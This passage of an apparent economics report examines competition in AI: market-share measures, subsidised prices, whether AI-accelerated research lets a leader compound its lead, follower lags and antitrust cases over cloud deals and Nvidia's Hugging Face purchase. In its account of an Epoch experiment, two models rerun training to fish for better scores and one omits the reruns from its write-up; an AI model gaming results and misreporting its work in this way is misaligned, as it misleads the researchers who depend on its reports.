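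Market shares measured by revenue and by tokens diverge when developers charge different prices. If one developer sells 20 trillion tokens at $5 per million and another sells 80 trillion at 50 cents per million, the first has 20 percent of the tokens but 71 percent of the revenue. Revenue also excludes use by people who run an open-weight model on their own computers, and it can count the same use twice when a coding company buys tokens and resells them within its own product.

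Download counts have the opposite problem, because they leave out closed models such as Claude, which nobody can download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) tracks 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, but one download might serve millions of people or never be used. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) therefore combine downloads with other signs of use, including the number of new models that developers build from each model. They conclude that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025.

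Web traffic data cover people who visit a chatbot's site but not those who use it through an app or another company's software. They also give the same weight to a brief visit and a day's work. In a survey, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), ChatGPT's lead over Google's Gemini was much larger among main tools than in overall use. In the past month, 85.7 percent of respondents had used ChatGPT and 77.4 percent had used Gemini, while 58.2 percent called ChatGPT their main tool and 25.4 percent chose Gemini.

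Market shares also depend on whether one counts users, subscribers or spending. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers in February 2026, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), so about 6 percent of its users paid. The New Consumer (2026) reports that Claude has far fewer paying users than ChatGPT but that each spends much more. Card records can also disagree about how fast Claude is growing. Anthropic's share of buyers tripled from January to April in Egan and colleagues' data, while The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) cites records of 28 million consumers in which the number of people paying for Claude grew by about 75 percent between January and June.

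The share held by open-weight models depends even more on the measure. The following figures for 2025 and 2026 come from Demirer and colleagues, a later post by Tunguz, Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, and a Mozilla report summarised in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

| Source of the data | Date | Measure | Open-weight share |
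|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | December 2025 | Tokens | 25% |
| OpenRouter | 2026 | Tokens, where the model is named | 69% |
| Vercel, another gateway to many models | April 2026 | Tokens | 11% |
| Vercel | August 22, 2026 | Tokens | 62% |
| Mozilla | 2026 | Tokens | 20% |
| Mozilla | 2026 | Revenue | 4% |

Both gateways attract developers who want to switch models easily, so change is probably faster there than in the wider market. Still, the rise is large enough that the 2025 finding that most OpenRouter customers avoided open-weight models is out of date. Mozilla's two figures imply that open-weight tokens sold for about 83 percent less than closed ones, close to the discount that Demirer and colleagues measured.

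Thomas argues that when nobody can calculate reliable market shares, an authority has to study competition directly rather than define the market, measure shares and judge market power in separate steps. He recommends more customer surveys. In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, Aoki (2026) proposes a dashboard that combines market power with entry, innovation, changes in firms' rank, switching and access to important inputs. This would capture turnover that a single year's shares don't show. But the weights vary between technologies and over time, so two authorities using the same dashboard could disagree about whether a firm is dominant.

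### Subsidies and a runaway model

Today's prices may depend on investors' willingness to fund losses. Outsiders can't tell whether a price is subsidised without knowing what it costs to serve a customer, which economists often infer from demand. With an elasticity of −4.6, a $20 subscription implies a cost of about $15.65 if the seller is maximising its current profit. But a developer that keeps prices low to gain customers might be spending $25 on each one with the same elasticity, so demand data alone would not reveal the loss.

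OpenAI's price cuts in July 2026 show how hard it is to tell whether lower prices reflect lower costs or a subsidy. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI cut Terra's price by 20 percent and Luna's by 80 percent, and credited a third model, Sol, with making the service more efficient. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* mentions a 20 percent reduction in the cost of serving the model and a gain of more than 15 percent in token-generation efficiency. If both applied fully to Luna, they would lower its cost by about 30 percent. The rest of Luna's price cut could have come from other savings, a smaller profit margin or investors' money.

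If investors are subsidizing low prices, the number of competitors may fall. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a crash, as happened with American railways. Customers who switch easily would then have fewer providers to choose from.

Current data are also a poor guide to what would happen if one model became much better than its rivals. The subscriber in the earlier example would leave ChatGPT at $23 because Claude was nearly as good. If a new version of ChatGPT were worth $60 a month to her and Claude were still worth $28 at a price of $20, OpenAI could charge her almost $52, even though her tastes had not changed and she could still switch at any time. Egan and colleagues likewise say that a provider could gain market power by reaching a quality that its rivals cannot match.

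Customers' readiness to switch now holds prices down, but it would also lead them to move to a clear leader if one emerged, so today's competition depends on the gap between models staying small. OpenAI was something like a clear leader in 2023, when GPT-4 held the top test scores for about a year. That period is a weak precedent because few people had yet built their work around AI, and OpenRouter has too little usage data from before 2025 to show how business customers would have responded to higher prices.

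## Whether a lead in AI compounds: evidence from AI-run research

How long the best models stay close in quality depends partly on the intelligence feedback loop, in which a laboratory's better models help it build the next ones faster than its rivals can. Korinek and Vipra wrote that this loop depends on further progress not getting harder too fast, but in 2024 they had almost no data on it. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 provide some data, though they seem at first to disagree.

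### What a six-month lead is worth

Let A be a developer's capability, measured as the computing it would take to train an equally good model with some fixed, older method. Suppose that

dA/dt = cA^φ,

where c sets the general pace and φ combines two opposing effects. Better AI does more of the research, which raises φ, and each discovery leaves harder ones behind, which lowers it. If φ is 1, capability grows by a steady percentage, as in Bostrom's exponential example. Below 1 the percentage falls over time. Above 1 it rises, and the equation reaches infinity on a definite date, so it must stop being true before then.

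Suppose a follower repeats the leader's path six months later. The table gives the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's. A starts at 1 and c is 1 per year, so capability first doubles in eight or nine months.

| Time since the start | φ = 0.8 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 years | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 years | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 4 years | 1.3 | 1.6 | 7.6 |

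The lag is six months throughout. This would be true even if the follower copied nothing, as long as both developers obeyed the same equation, because the follower would move as fast at each level as the leader did. The loop alone therefore does not lengthen the lead in months, but it does change how large a gap in level those months represent. To gain more months, the leader needs some further advantage, such as more computing than the follower will have when it reaches the same level. Copying shortens the lag.

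A fixed lag also matters more when progress is fast. A developer six months behind trails the leader by a factor of 2^(6/8), or 1.7, if capability doubles every eight months, and by 2^(6/4), or 2.8, if it doubles every four.

These ratios compare amounts of computing, and customers may hardly notice the difference. Under the scaling law that Goldstein and Salib rely on, 2.8 times as much computing lowers a model's error by only about 5 percent. That could still decide who wins the customers with long, fragile tasks, but it falls far short of letting the winner dominate the world.

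### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research comes from a single company. METR, which evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied test results for released and unreleased models, as well as records of computing, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

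The published part of the calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

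METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, which is the closest the assessment comes to testing Korinek and Vipra's condition.

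Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. On the other hand, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), reports that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

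Anthropic is slightly more cautious than some of its readers about how much AI has already accelerated progress. Its safety policy has a threshold for progress that reaches, or that the company expects to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended share filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall pace, not on what it had observed from current models.

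### From faster researchers to faster progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a doubling of progress implies a much larger gain for the researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

AI capability depends on both training compute and better methods, but AI help speeds up only the methods. If methods supplied between half and two thirds of earlier progress, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 times. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If experiments and labour matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so discovering methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

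Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to sustain the new pace. Cotra guesses, with great uncertainty, that Anthropic's researchers now get about ten times as much done. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, although people are poor judges of their own productivity.

Tadepalli disputes how much of the credit belongs to AI. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has good reason to buy more computing to test them, and METR's point about training compute does not cover computing used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation of Greenblatt's in which

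software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

In this equation, progress becomes 2.4 times as fast with either five times the labour and no extra computing, or 2.4 times as much of both labour and computing. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half after accounting for extra research computing.

Who is right matters for competition because the more the acceleration depends on experiments, the more a lead in AI resembles an ordinary lead in spending. By the same equation, a rival whose researchers get half as much done could keep up by running 2.3 times as many experiments. Any rival with enough money could pay for those experiments, even though it couldn't buy another laboratory's unreleased model.

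Spending can compound too. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a loop in which more capable models bring in more revenue, which buys more computing. Because the loop depends on sales, a price war or a cheap open-weight rival can interrupt it. The loop has not yet favoured the company with the most revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's, from a smaller base, about tenfold.

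One year of faster progress is also weak evidence about φ. Capability grew by a larger percentage after it had already grown a lot, which is consistent with a φ above 1, but a single jump in c would look the same over twelve months. Such a jump has a precedent. An Epoch AI analysis from April 2026 found that several measures of capability began to rise faster around the time in 2024 when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. This new technique spread to other developers instead of producing compounding gains in one laboratory.

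### An invention that two models failed to make

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether a model could carry out a whole research project alone. Epoch asked two models to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training on large amounts of text. Each model had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

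On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But its technique slowed training, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15 percent. Most of Sol's gain seems to have come from older methods it already had access to. According to the full report (Owen 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, which is no real improvement.

Both models presented their work as more successful than it was. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote while working that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up omitted the reruns. A laboratory that used such models for research would have to pay people to check everything they produced, which would reduce the time saved.

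No model in any of these tests matched the original paper's result, although the human method was probably in the newer models' training data and Epoch gave Fable 5 the paper's text. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments.

These results are compatible with METR's because Epoch tested AI without human researchers, while METR studied a company with many of them. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Faster human researchers are enough for Korinek and Vipra's loop, but Good's intelligence explosion would need models to do what Sol and Fable 5 failed to do.

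The experiment covers one invention, and its budget of some thousands of dollars is tiny compared with a laboratory's. It will also become outdated quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

### How far behind the followers are

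On December 3, 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 177 days behind. Raschka (2026) calculated these lags in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by counting how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar estimate from Mozilla. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) gives a larger figure for China of up to nine months, and points to export controls on chips and a crackdown on copying American models.

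The next table converts each lag into a ratio of capability, using the two speeds from earlier.

| Follower | Lag | Leader's advantage if capability doubles every eight months | Leader's advantage if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 93 days | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Chinese open-weight models (Mozilla) | 4 months | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Amazon Ergo (Raschka) | 177 days | 1.7 | 2.7 |
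| Chinese models, high estimate (Ahmed) | 9 months | 2.2 | 4.8 |

A follower could thus stay the same number of days behind and still fall further behind in capability. If progress has doubled in speed, Kimi's 93-day lag represents about the same capability gap as a six-month lag did before.

The choice of tests affects all such estimates. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging every model by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular period. Nearly every model now scores close to the maximum on an old test, so the gap seems to vanish. Another way to check the gap is to look at what people use the models for. Cloutier and colleagues say that hardly anyone did valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model in early 2025, whereas the open-weight models of summer 2026 could handle many of the coding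 jobs that had driven Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

The number of followers matters as well as the typical lag. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American companies at the frontier with dozens of Chinese developers that take turns leading the followers. A leader's prices depend on its closest follower. With dozens of followers trying different approaches, the closest is likely to be much closer than the average, and the failure of any one of them changes little.

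### How the leaders' knowledge gets out

Published research used to be the easiest way for followers to copy leaders. Korinek and Vipra recall that most laboratories shared their findings about model design quite freely until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and that competition then ended the practice. Some research is still published, including the paper that supplied the training technique in Epoch's experiment. But models that had that paper still failed, which shows that a follower needs skill and several attempts to turn a published idea into a working system.

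Distillation means training a model on the answers of a leader's model, as Stanford researchers did with Alpaca. It can pass on the results of expensive research that the leader never published. The leader can limit distillation by watching for suspicious customers. If that worked, it would probably lengthen followers' lag, though nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

Researchers also carry knowledge with them when they change jobs. Korinek and Vipra say that newcomers often have to hire people from the market leaders and pay them extra to move, because it takes years to train an expert. Former OpenAI employees, for example, founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreeing with OpenAI's commercial direction, and in March 2024 Anthropic briefly had the top model on the public leaderboard. But leaders have an advantage in keeping staff, since researchers like to work where there is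 plenty of computing power and other good researchers.

AI-run research could limit how much rivals learn by hiring a lab's researchers. If ten people and a thousand copies of a model make a discovery, rivals can hire away only ten people, and each may understand less of the work than a researcher would have in 2023.

Anthropic's redactions are indirect evidence that copying still works. The company told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If rivals could not gain by imitating the leader, it would not need to hide the details of its bottlenecks. The redactions also show a leader trying to make τ, the follower's lag, as long as possible.

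### When every leader speeds up

Suppose that a speed-up reaches every developer, so that the leader and a follower with capability B obey the earlier equation with the same c. Dividing the follower's equation by the leader's gives

dB/dA = (B/A)^φ,

and c has dropped out. How far behind the follower is when the leader reaches any given level does not depend on the general pace of research.

Suppose φ is 1 and the leader is six months, or 1.7 times, ahead. A new generation of coding tools then doubles the pace for both. The leader remains 1.7 times ahead, and the lag falls from six months to three. The lag falls by less if AI cannot shorten part of it, such as the time it takes to build a data centre. In the worst case, the lag stays at six months and the ratio rises to 2.8, as in the earlier example.

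A single winner therefore requires more than speed. φ could stay above 1 for long enough that being ahead raises the leader's growth rate above everyone else's, or only one firm could get a speed-up. If a leader that is six months ahead starts to double its capability every four months while the follower still doubles every eight, then after a year the leader is 4.8 times as capable as the follower instead of 1.7 times, and its lead has grown to nine months.

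The published figures are only weak evidence about whether Anthropic's speed-up is specific to Anthropic. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic was gaining on other developers. METR offered two more mundane explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

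Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that these two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, held the top two places on Epoch's index in November, so Anthropic is not far ahead of every competitor in publicly available models. When Hong tried both models on Epoch's own work, neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, so neither can yet replace a researcher.

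### Models that nobody can buy

Public rankings leave out the models that matter most to the loop, because a laboratory may use a model for its own research long before releasing it, and may never release it. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, with the release of Claude Mythos, and an otherwise steady rate of progress. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that reading much harder to defend.

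The measured lags also leave out models that the leader has not yet released. Suppose a leader uses each model internally for three months before selling it. A follower that is 93 days behind the leader's public model is then about six months behind the model the leader's own researchers are using. If the leader extends the internal period to nine months, the follower may appear to catch up with the frontier only because the leader is releasing its models later.

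Withholding a model also prevents rivals from distilling it or using it in their own research. A leader that sells its top coding model gives up some of its advantage, because other developers' engineers can use it to work faster, as far as the seller's terms allow. Releasing a model therefore helps rivals keep up more than market shares indicate.

Keeping a model secret costs a laboratory money, and rivals with slightly weaker models can win customers in the meantime. The chips that run thousands of copies of the model for research could have served paying customers instead. A laboratory short of chips has to keep choosing between the two uses, and the choice gets harder as outside demand grows.

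## Chips, cloud and distribution: official inquiries and court cases

Most of the chips that AI laboratories use for research and for serving customers come from Nvidia, and many developers rent them from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which also build their own models. A newcomer with an excellent model may therefore depend on competitors for its computers, and for the phones and office software through which people would find its product. This is why competition authorities have spent as much effort on chips, cloud and distribution as on models.

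### How a firm in one layer can shut out rivals in the next

A firm can foreclose rivals, or shut them out, by refusing to supply them or carry their products, but it can also use less obvious methods. A chipmaker can bundle by allocating more chips to customers who also buy its networking equipment. A phone maker can accept money to make one assistant the default. A cloud provider can invest in a developer on condition that the developer spends the money on its cloud.

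A firm that forecloses a rival gives up the revenue it earns from that rival, so foreclosure is profitable only if enough of the rival's customers switch to the firm's own product. Suppose a cloud provider earns $5 a month from computing for each customer of a rival chatbot, and $12 from each customer of its own. Cutting the rival off is profitable if more than about 42 percent (5/12) of the rival's customers switch to the provider's chatbot. But if the rival can rent computers elsewhere, the provider loses the $5 per customer and gains nothing. Authorities therefore usually ask whether a firm is able to foreclose, whether it would profit, and whether customers would suffer.

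If the provider owns 20 percent of the rival, and the rival earns $5 on each customer, cutting the rival off costs the provider another $1 per customer, and the threshold rises to 50 percent. The investment protects that developer, but it also gives the provider a new reason to disadvantage other developers, because the provider now profits when their customers move to either its own chatbot or the rival's.

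The main argument for integration is that it can remove a double markup. Suppose that each subscriber to a chatbot uses $20 of computing a month, and that at a monthly price of p dollars, 100 − p million people subscribe. One monopolist owns the cloud and another owns the chatbot. The cloud owner maximizes its profit by charging the developer $60 per subscriber. The developer then charges $80, and 20 million people subscribe. A single owner of both would charge $60 and have 40 million subscribers. Its profit would be $1.6 billion a month, compared with $1.2 billion for the two firms combined, so both the owner and the customers would gain. The saving is largest where the cloud owner has a lot of market power, which is also where foreclosure could do the most harm.

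Integration can also secure supply. A developer needs to know that thousands of chips will be available next year, and a cloud provider wants a committed customer before it builds a data centre to house the chips. A long contract can solve both problems without a change of ownership, but it ties the developer to that provider.

### What the inquiries could see

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *AI Foundation Models: Initial Report* in September 2023. It considered the outcome still open, and thought much would depend on whether developers could keep getting data, computing and expertise, and whether customers could switch. By April 2024 the CMA was more worried. Its update that month counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving the same six firms: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. This count gives a small reseller agreement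 the same weight as a multibillion-dollar investment. The CMA feared that firms controlling inputs would withhold them, that established firms would steer their existing customers towards particular models, and that partnerships would strengthen both kinds of power.

In a joint statement on July 23, 2024, the CMA, the European Commission, the US Department of Justice and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) named much the same risks. They also set out three principles: fair dealing, choice, and interoperability, meaning that different firms' products should work together. They presented no new evidence and kept their decisions separate, so the statement is a good guide to what officials were looking for but not to what firms had done.

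The FTC could obtain more information than the others, because American law lets it order companies to answer questions and hand over internal documents even when it suspects no offence. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) described the results a year later. By then, according to press reports and company statements, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

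Staff found that the cloud companies received significant equity and some rights to share revenue. To varying degrees, they also had rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to be the exclusive supplier. The developers received discounted computing and had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud, which the report calls circular spending. Suppose a cloud provider invests $4 billion, and the developer spends $3 billion of it on computing that costs the provider $2 billion to supply. The provider gets a $4 billion stake for a net outlay of $3 billion, and other cloud companies lose a $3 billion customer.

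These terms are the report's findings of fact, but staff combined or anonymised confidential details, so readers often cannot tell which company agreed to which terms. The possible harms are more speculative, and staff listed them as three "areas to watch": access to computing and engineers, the cost of changing cloud provider, and the cloud companies' access to sensitive information about their partners. Staff wrote that the report was not a formal legal or economic analysis and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, agreed with the report only in part, in a statement cited by the law firm Troutman (2025). Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days later.

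Switching costs are now less of a concern for the two developers in the FTC's study. In November 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion from Microsoft, so each became a large customer of the other's main backer. Small developers with a single investor have much less bargaining power, and the FTC did not study any.

The orders covered the agreements and the reasons for them, their practical effects, competition between the companies, the supply of inputs, and information given to other governments. Neither the orders, the CMA nor the joint statement addressed what a developer could do with an overwhelming technological lead. The merger reviews and court cases since then have not examined strategic dominance either, so the lack of findings about it is not evidence that the danger is small.

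The FTC found that the cloud companies, which build competing models, had access to intellectual property related to their partners' most advanced models. The agreements could also let the two sides place engineers in each other's companies. This still bears on Bostrom's argument, because a developer with such a partner would find it harder to keep a discovery to itself, which would help at least one follower. But if the leader and its backer shared everything and nobody else learned of it, they would amount to a single, better-funded leader.

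### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

A large company can also obtain much of what makes a start-up valuable without buying it. Microsoft did this with Inflection in March 2024, Amazon with Adept that June, and Google with Character.AI in August. Each company hired the start-up's founders and other staff, licensed its technology and paid a fee. The start-ups continued to exist, but without many of the people who had built their models.

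These deals test merger law because it mostly concerns the purchase of companies. American firms must notify the authorities before completing certain large mergers and acquisitions. Job offers and a non-exclusive licence may not require notice, but the authorities can still challenge deals that firms did not have to report.

The gap is older than generative AI. A 2021 FTC study, cited in the FTC staff report, found that Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft made 616 unreported acquisitions from 2010 to 2019. More than three quarters of the deals barred founders and key employees from competing with the buyer, which suggests that buyers were often paying partly for the people.

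The CMA gave the clearest answers about how merger law applies to AI deals, as the table shows.

| Deal | CMA's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024: a merger, but allowed | The staff, their knowledge and the licence together counted as a business, but the loss of competition was small |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: outside its powers | Anthropic's UK sales and the firms' combined market share were too small |
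| Google and Anthropic | November 2024: outside its powers | Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: outside its powers | Microsoft had influence over OpenAI, but had not moved from influence to control |

The Inflection decision established that hiring a team and licensing its work can be a merger under British law. Germany's competition authority reached a similar view that November but could not review the deal, because Inflection did hardly any business in Germany. The CMA's decision is less informative about harm, because Inflection's chatbot had too few users for there to be much existing competition to protect, and nobody can know what the team would have built on its own.

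Nvidia has since made a much larger deal of this kind. In 2025 it paid $20 billion, about thirty times what Microsoft paid for its Inflection licence, to license the technology of Groq, a chip start-up, and hire its top executives. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, writes that the Justice Department was reportedly examining whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid a merger review.

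### Nvidia, Hugging Face and Run:ai

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) reports that the site hosts more than three million models and 500,000 datasets and serves more than 18 million developers and 200,000 companies. The deal is worth $12.93 billion, including up to about $1 billion to keep employees. Hugging Face's shareholders would receive about $11.9 billion, 79 times its annual revenue of $150 million. Nvidia may expect that revenue to grow quickly, or it may value influence over the site where developers choose their models.

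The Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI and a way to hurt its rivals, according to two unnamed people cited by Reuters. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) adds that CNBC separately confirmed an inquiry but did not report the questions. At the end of October, the department had not publicly challenged the deal or announced a "second request", the formal demand for documents that begins an in-depth merger review. On December 4, Nvidia still hoped to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approved it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

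Nvidia could favour its own chips without removing any models from Hugging Face. CUDA, the software that millions of developers use to program Nvidia's chips, does not work with other companies' chips. As the site's owner, Nvidia could prepare each new model for CUDA first, make its own hardware the default option, or neglect support for rival chips. It has promised that the site will keep working with other chipmakers and cloud providers. Developers could also easily publish the same files elsewhere, which limits how far Nvidia could favour its own chips, but persuading 18 million people to look elsewhere would be much harder.

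The American inquiry goes beyond Hugging Face. Officials are reportedly looking at Nvidia's investments and its purchase of SchedMD, whose software schedules work on supercomputers. They also want to know whether Nvidia offered larger chip allocations to customers who bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. If that happened during a shortage, customers might have accepted products they did not want in order to get the chips they needed. The allegation is unproven, and 鲍 notes that an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing. In July, France's competition authority described a separate French inquiry as almost complete, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*.

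In Europe, a dispute over a much smaller purchase may affect who can review the Hugging Face deal. Nvidia announced in 2024 that it would buy Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers use their AI chips more efficiently. Run:ai's revenue was negligible, so the deal fell below the EU's and Italy's thresholds for merger review. But Italian law lets the national authority "call in" a smaller deal that may threaten competition. Italy used this power and then asked the European Commission to take over the case. According to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, the Commission found no competition concerns and allowed the purchase without conditions.

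Nvidia sued anyway, because it disputes the Commission's right to review the Run:ai deal. In September 2024 the EU's highest court had ruled, in a case about the genetic testing companies Illumina and Grail, that the Commission could not accept referrals from countries with no power to review a deal themselves. After that ruling, seven countries withdrew their requests for a review of Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Run:ai was the first referral the Commission accepted afterwards, according to the law firm Weil's *Catch me if you can*.

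Nvidia argues that Italy's call-in power is too loosely defined and discretionary to support a referral, and that accepting one undermines legal certainty. It also argues that Italy made its request too late (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-15/25*, 2025). At a hearing in March 2026, judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged Italy's decision in the Italian courts (Boyce, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*, 2026). The EU's General Court is due to rule on December 16, 2026.

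The ruling could affect whether the European Commission can review the next deal, though it cannot show whether Nvidia harmed competition. Bologa (2026) notes in *AI Antitrust* that the Commission would not normally review the Hugging Face purchase, because the EU threshold requires at least two of the companies to have more than €250 million each in EU-wide sales. If Nvidia loses, a country with a power like Italy's could still call the purchase in and refer it to the Commission. If Nvidia wins on its first argument, countries may lose that option, even though AI start-ups can be important long before they have much revenue. A win on timing alone would have a much narrower effect.

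Bologa also reports that European regulators are scrutinising Nvidia's promise to keep the site open, and that ten civil society organisations have asked them to investigate the purchase. The organisations fear that Europe could adopt open models to escape its dependence on a few companies' models, but then become dependent on Nvidia's chips.

### Generative AI in the Google search case

The American case over Google's search engine began in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, but generative AI had a large effect on how it ended. In August 2024 the federal judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the exclusive default on their devices and browsers. Google had spent $26.3 billion on such payments in 2021. The Justice Department asked Mehta to make Google sell its browser, Chrome.

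Mehta treated generative AI as a reason for caution when he decided on remedies in September 2025. Chatbots had started to answer questions that people once typed into Google, and their developers were better funded than most earlier challengers in search. He refused to order the sale of Chrome. He also let Google keep paying for default placement as long as the contracts were not exclusive, partly because a ban could have badly hurt the browser and phone companies that depend on the money.

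Mehta also recognised that Google could use the same methods to promote its own chatbot. A Google executive had testified that the company began paying Samsung in January 2025 to install the Gemini app on its phones. The ruling therefore forbids exclusive contracts for Gemini as well as for Google's search engine, Chrome and its older voice assistant. In December 2025 Mehta limited default contracts, including those for AI apps, to one year so that rivals can bid more often.

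The ruling also requires Google to share parts of its search index and some data about users' searches with qualified competitors, which can include AI developers. OpenAI had testified that Google refused in 2024 to supply search results for ChatGPT. If the search experiments described earlier are a guide, the data should help a small entrant far more than they would help Bing.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data-sharing orders in the meantime. The Justice Department and most of the states that had joined the case filed their own appeal in February. Until the federal appeals court in Washington rules on both appeals, the remedies remain an uncertain precedent.

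Distribution may still matter even if AI brings new competition to search, as predicted. In January 2026 Apple announced that a new version of Siri, its voice assistant, would use Google's Gemini models. This agreement differs from a default contract, which decides which product people see first, because it puts Google's models inside Apple's product, where users may not know whose models they are using.

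### AI assistants and the products around them

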